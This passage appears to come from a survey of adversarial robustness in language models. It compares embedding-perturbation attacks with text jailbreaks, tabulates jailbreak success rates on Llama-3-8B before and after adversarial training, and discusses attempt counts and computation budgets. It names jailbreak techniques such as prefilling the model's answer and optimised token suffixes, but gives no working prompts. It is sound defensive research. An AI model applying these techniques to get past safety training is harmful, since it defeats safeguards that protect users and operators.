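A perturbation's size can also be compared with the distance from one token's embedding to the nearest other token's. For BERT-tiny, a very small language model, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.106 and a minimum of 0.030, so a radius of 0.001 is about 1% of the median distance. This comparison is easy to interpret, but it works only for embeddings.

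### From activations to text

Someone who uses a chatbot through a website can choose the text but cannot set the activations directly. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) describes two exceptions: systems that insert retrieved documents directly as activations, and models that insert images the same way. People who run an open model can also change anything inside it.

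Robustness to small embedding perturbations doesn't by itself guarantee robustness to text attacks. In the BERT-tiny example, a radius of 0.001 is too small to include any token swap. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves a link for a simplified model, in which a larger training radius lowers an upper bound on the error under text attacks. For real chatbots, the link has to be shown by experiment.

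Sheshadri and colleagues provide some of the best evidence. The table gives the success rates of five text attacks on Llama-3-8B, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal, embedding and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewording by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
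| Computer-optimised text | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus optimised text | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Refusal training without an attack accounts for much of the improvement, so it is fairer to compare the last two columns. Adversarial training lowered the success rate of the attack that starts the model's answer by about half, and the other three rates by more than three quarters. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand.

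Xhonneux and colleagues tested the link more directly. Across versions of one chatbot, Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under an optimised text attack. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. A control experiment is more convincing, because the same fine-tuning without perturbations did not improve robustness.

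The gain doesn't extend to every kind of text attack. Tamber and colleagues found that training on perturbed embeddings made edits less effective but did not reliably help when an attacker inserted an unrelated sentence.

### Attempts, computation and control

An attacker may care less about the size of a change than about the effort of finding it, so researchers also measure that effort. The number of attempts matters most for a chatbot behind a website, because the operator can limit how many an attacker gets. Easley and Farquhar gave an attacker ten tries per request, each with 60 optimised tokens. At least one try succeeded on 57.1% of requests to the released Gemma model and on 1.5% after their training. If each try had an independent 1% chance, at least one of ten tries would succeed about 10% of the time, and at least one of a hundred about 63% of the time. A success rate is therefore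 incomplete without the number of attempts, as robust accuracy is without a perturbation budget.

Computation matters more to an attacker who has a copy of the model. Chen and colleagues attacked a Llama-3-8B chatbot protected by a filter for improbable text. Their success rate rose from 88.0% after 100 search steps to 99.3% after 500. But when the tokens used in the search didn't exactly match those the model later received, the success rate after 100 steps was only 9.3%. As with image attacks, if an attack seems to need a lot of computation, the reason may be a poor implementation rather than a robust model.

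Text attacks also need far more computation than embedding attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes through the model to make one training example with an optimised text attack, and 20 with their own embedding-based method. This is the main reason to train on embeddings even when the threat is text.

Fort measures how much of the input an attacker has to control. In a model with 70 million parameters, controlling the activations of one token was enough to dictate about 24 output tokens, while an attacker limited to swapping tokens needed about eight swaps to dictate one output token. Most of this gap arises because a token's activations hold far more bits than the choice of a token. When control is counted in bits, the two attacks were within a factor of two of each other. Multiplying the activations by c doesn't change how many of them an attacker controls, so this measure avoids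 the scaling problem. Fort expects adversarial training to change how much an attacker has to control but did not test this.
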